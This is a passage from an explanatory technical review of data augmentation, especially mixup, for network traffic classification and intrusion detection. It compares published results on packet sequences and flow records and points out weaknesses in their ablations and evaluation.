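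The final method can also reduce accuracy on familiar traffic. The drop was often less than three points, but the convolutional network's F1 score fell from 0.957 to 0.862 on the combination split. Yan and colleagues didn't report the corresponding figures for plain mixup.

### The ablation leaves mixup's own share open

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the final method one at a time on the three DNS splits to see which ones matter. F1 usually fell most when they replaced mixup with frequency-domain mixing for pairs from different classes. Removing the initial disturbances or the windows usually affected F1 less, but without windows the false positive rate often rose sharply.

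So plain mixup is the better of these two ways to blend different classes. The experiment can't show whether blending them helps, because every variant did it. It also didn't test plain mixup with the initial disturbances added, which would have shown how much of the final method's lead comes from frequency-domain mixing.

A separate test varied α and the window length on the browser split. Several models did much worse when α rose above 1, which is a reason to start with weak or moderate mixing on packet sequences. The main experiments also used the recommended values, α = 1 and windows of ten packets. If Yan and colleagues chose them from this test, the results on the browser split are biased somewhat in favour of their method.

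### Eighteen augmentations on familiar traffic

Wang, Finamore and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of augmentations in an earlier and more carefully repeated study, *Data Augmentation for Traffic Classification*, but only on traffic from the same datasets they used for training. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise the app behind a connection from the size, direction and timing of its first 20 packets. They compared 18 augmentations, including CutMix but not plain mixup, over 80 random splits of each dataset.

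MIRAGE-19 covers 20 Android apps, MIRAGE-22 covers nine video-meeting apps, and a private company dataset covers 100 applications. The first row of the table gives the F1 score in percent, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size. The other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Augmentation | MIRAGE-19 | MIRAGE-22 | Private company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.43 | 94.92 | 92.43 |
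| Shift part of the sequence | +4.40 | +2.02 | +0.95 |
| Shuffle segments | +3.67 | +1.97 | +0.89 |
| CutMix (swap segments between flows) | +2.65 | +1.40 | −0.21 |
| Blank random values | +2.55 | +1.29 | +1.25 |
| Add noise to sizes or timing | +0.89 | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| Insert averages of neighbouring packets | +0.44 | +0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reverse the sequence | −0.71 | −0.52 | −0.88 |

Changing the order of packets or blanking values generally worked better than changing the values themselves. CutMix helped on the two smaller datasets but did slight harm on the largest, which has 2.9 million flows. In the image experiments, mixing also helped most when data was scarce.

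Inserting averages is the augmentation in this benchmark most similar to mixup, although it averages packets within one flow and leaves the label unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that the trained network represented the altered flows largely apart from the originals. The better augmentations produced flows that were neither almost identical to real ones nor clearly separate from them. This hints that a network can separate flows with averaged packet sizes from real ones, but it isn't a test of mixup.

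The study also found that adding the altered flows to each batch alongside the originals worked better than replacing originals with them. Ordinary mixup replaces the originals, since every example in a batch is a blend. Keeping the unmixed flows in the batch as well may therefore help with packet sequences.

The ranking of augmentations on familiar traffic doesn't hold on new traffic. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, shuffling and blanking were among the better choices. In Yan and colleagues' browser split, they lowered TMWF's F1 score from 0.832 to 0.728 and 0.713, more than mixup did. The two studies used different tasks, networks and versions of these augmentations, but a gain on a random split doesn't guarantee a gain on another network.

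### Flow records: one partial test

Both of these studies use packet sequences. There is much less evidence for flow records. No one seems to have published a test of ordinary mixup, with mixed labels, on flow records from a different dataset, though one may exist. Corsini and Yang tested detectors on flow records from another network, but they avoided augmentation because they considered it a vague concept in intrusion detection.

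The closest test is in *Enhancing network traffic detection via interpolation augmentation and contrastive learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Their detector treats each endpoint as a point in a graph and each flow record as a link between two points. It creates new records by averaging the features of a malicious and a harmless record, as mixup does, but labels each new record with only one of the two classes, depending on the mixing weight. On photographs, replacing mixed labels with the label of the nearer original image removed most of mixup's benefit.

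They trained on one of two public datasets, BoT-IoT and UNSW-NB15, and tested on the other. The table shows the F1 score in percent, averaged over the two classes, with its standard deviation. The contrastive part trains the network to give similar representations to flows of the same class.

| Method | BoT-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 → BoT-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network alone | 84.13 ± 1.18 | 61.85 ± 21.53 |
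| With interpolation | 84.98 ± 3.55 | 82.35 ± 21.66 |
| With the contrastive part | 89.12 ± 2.78 | 93.55 ± 0.04 |
| With both | 90.24 ± 0.80 | 95.63 ± 1.27 |

Interpolation alone made almost no difference in one direction. It added 20 points in the other, but the spread between runs was more than 21 points. BoT-IoT has only 477 harmless records among more than 3.6 million, and they determine half of the averaged score, so a few hundred errors can change the score drastically. Interpolation added one to two points when the contrastive part was already in place.

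Even these gains may not come from averaging. The method draws malicious and harmless records in a fixed ratio, which changes how often the model trains on the rare class, and the experiments had no control that used the same records without mixing them. The paper also gives two contradictory versions of the labelling rule and doesn't explain how a model trained on records with 55 features could run on records with 33.

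Averaging flow records can make their columns inconsistent, such as when the mean packet size no longer matches the byte and packet counts. A packet sequence avoids this problem because it contains no totals or averages that have to agree. Yan and colleagues' results for mixup on packet sequences therefore don't necessarily apply to flow records, even when both describe the same connections.
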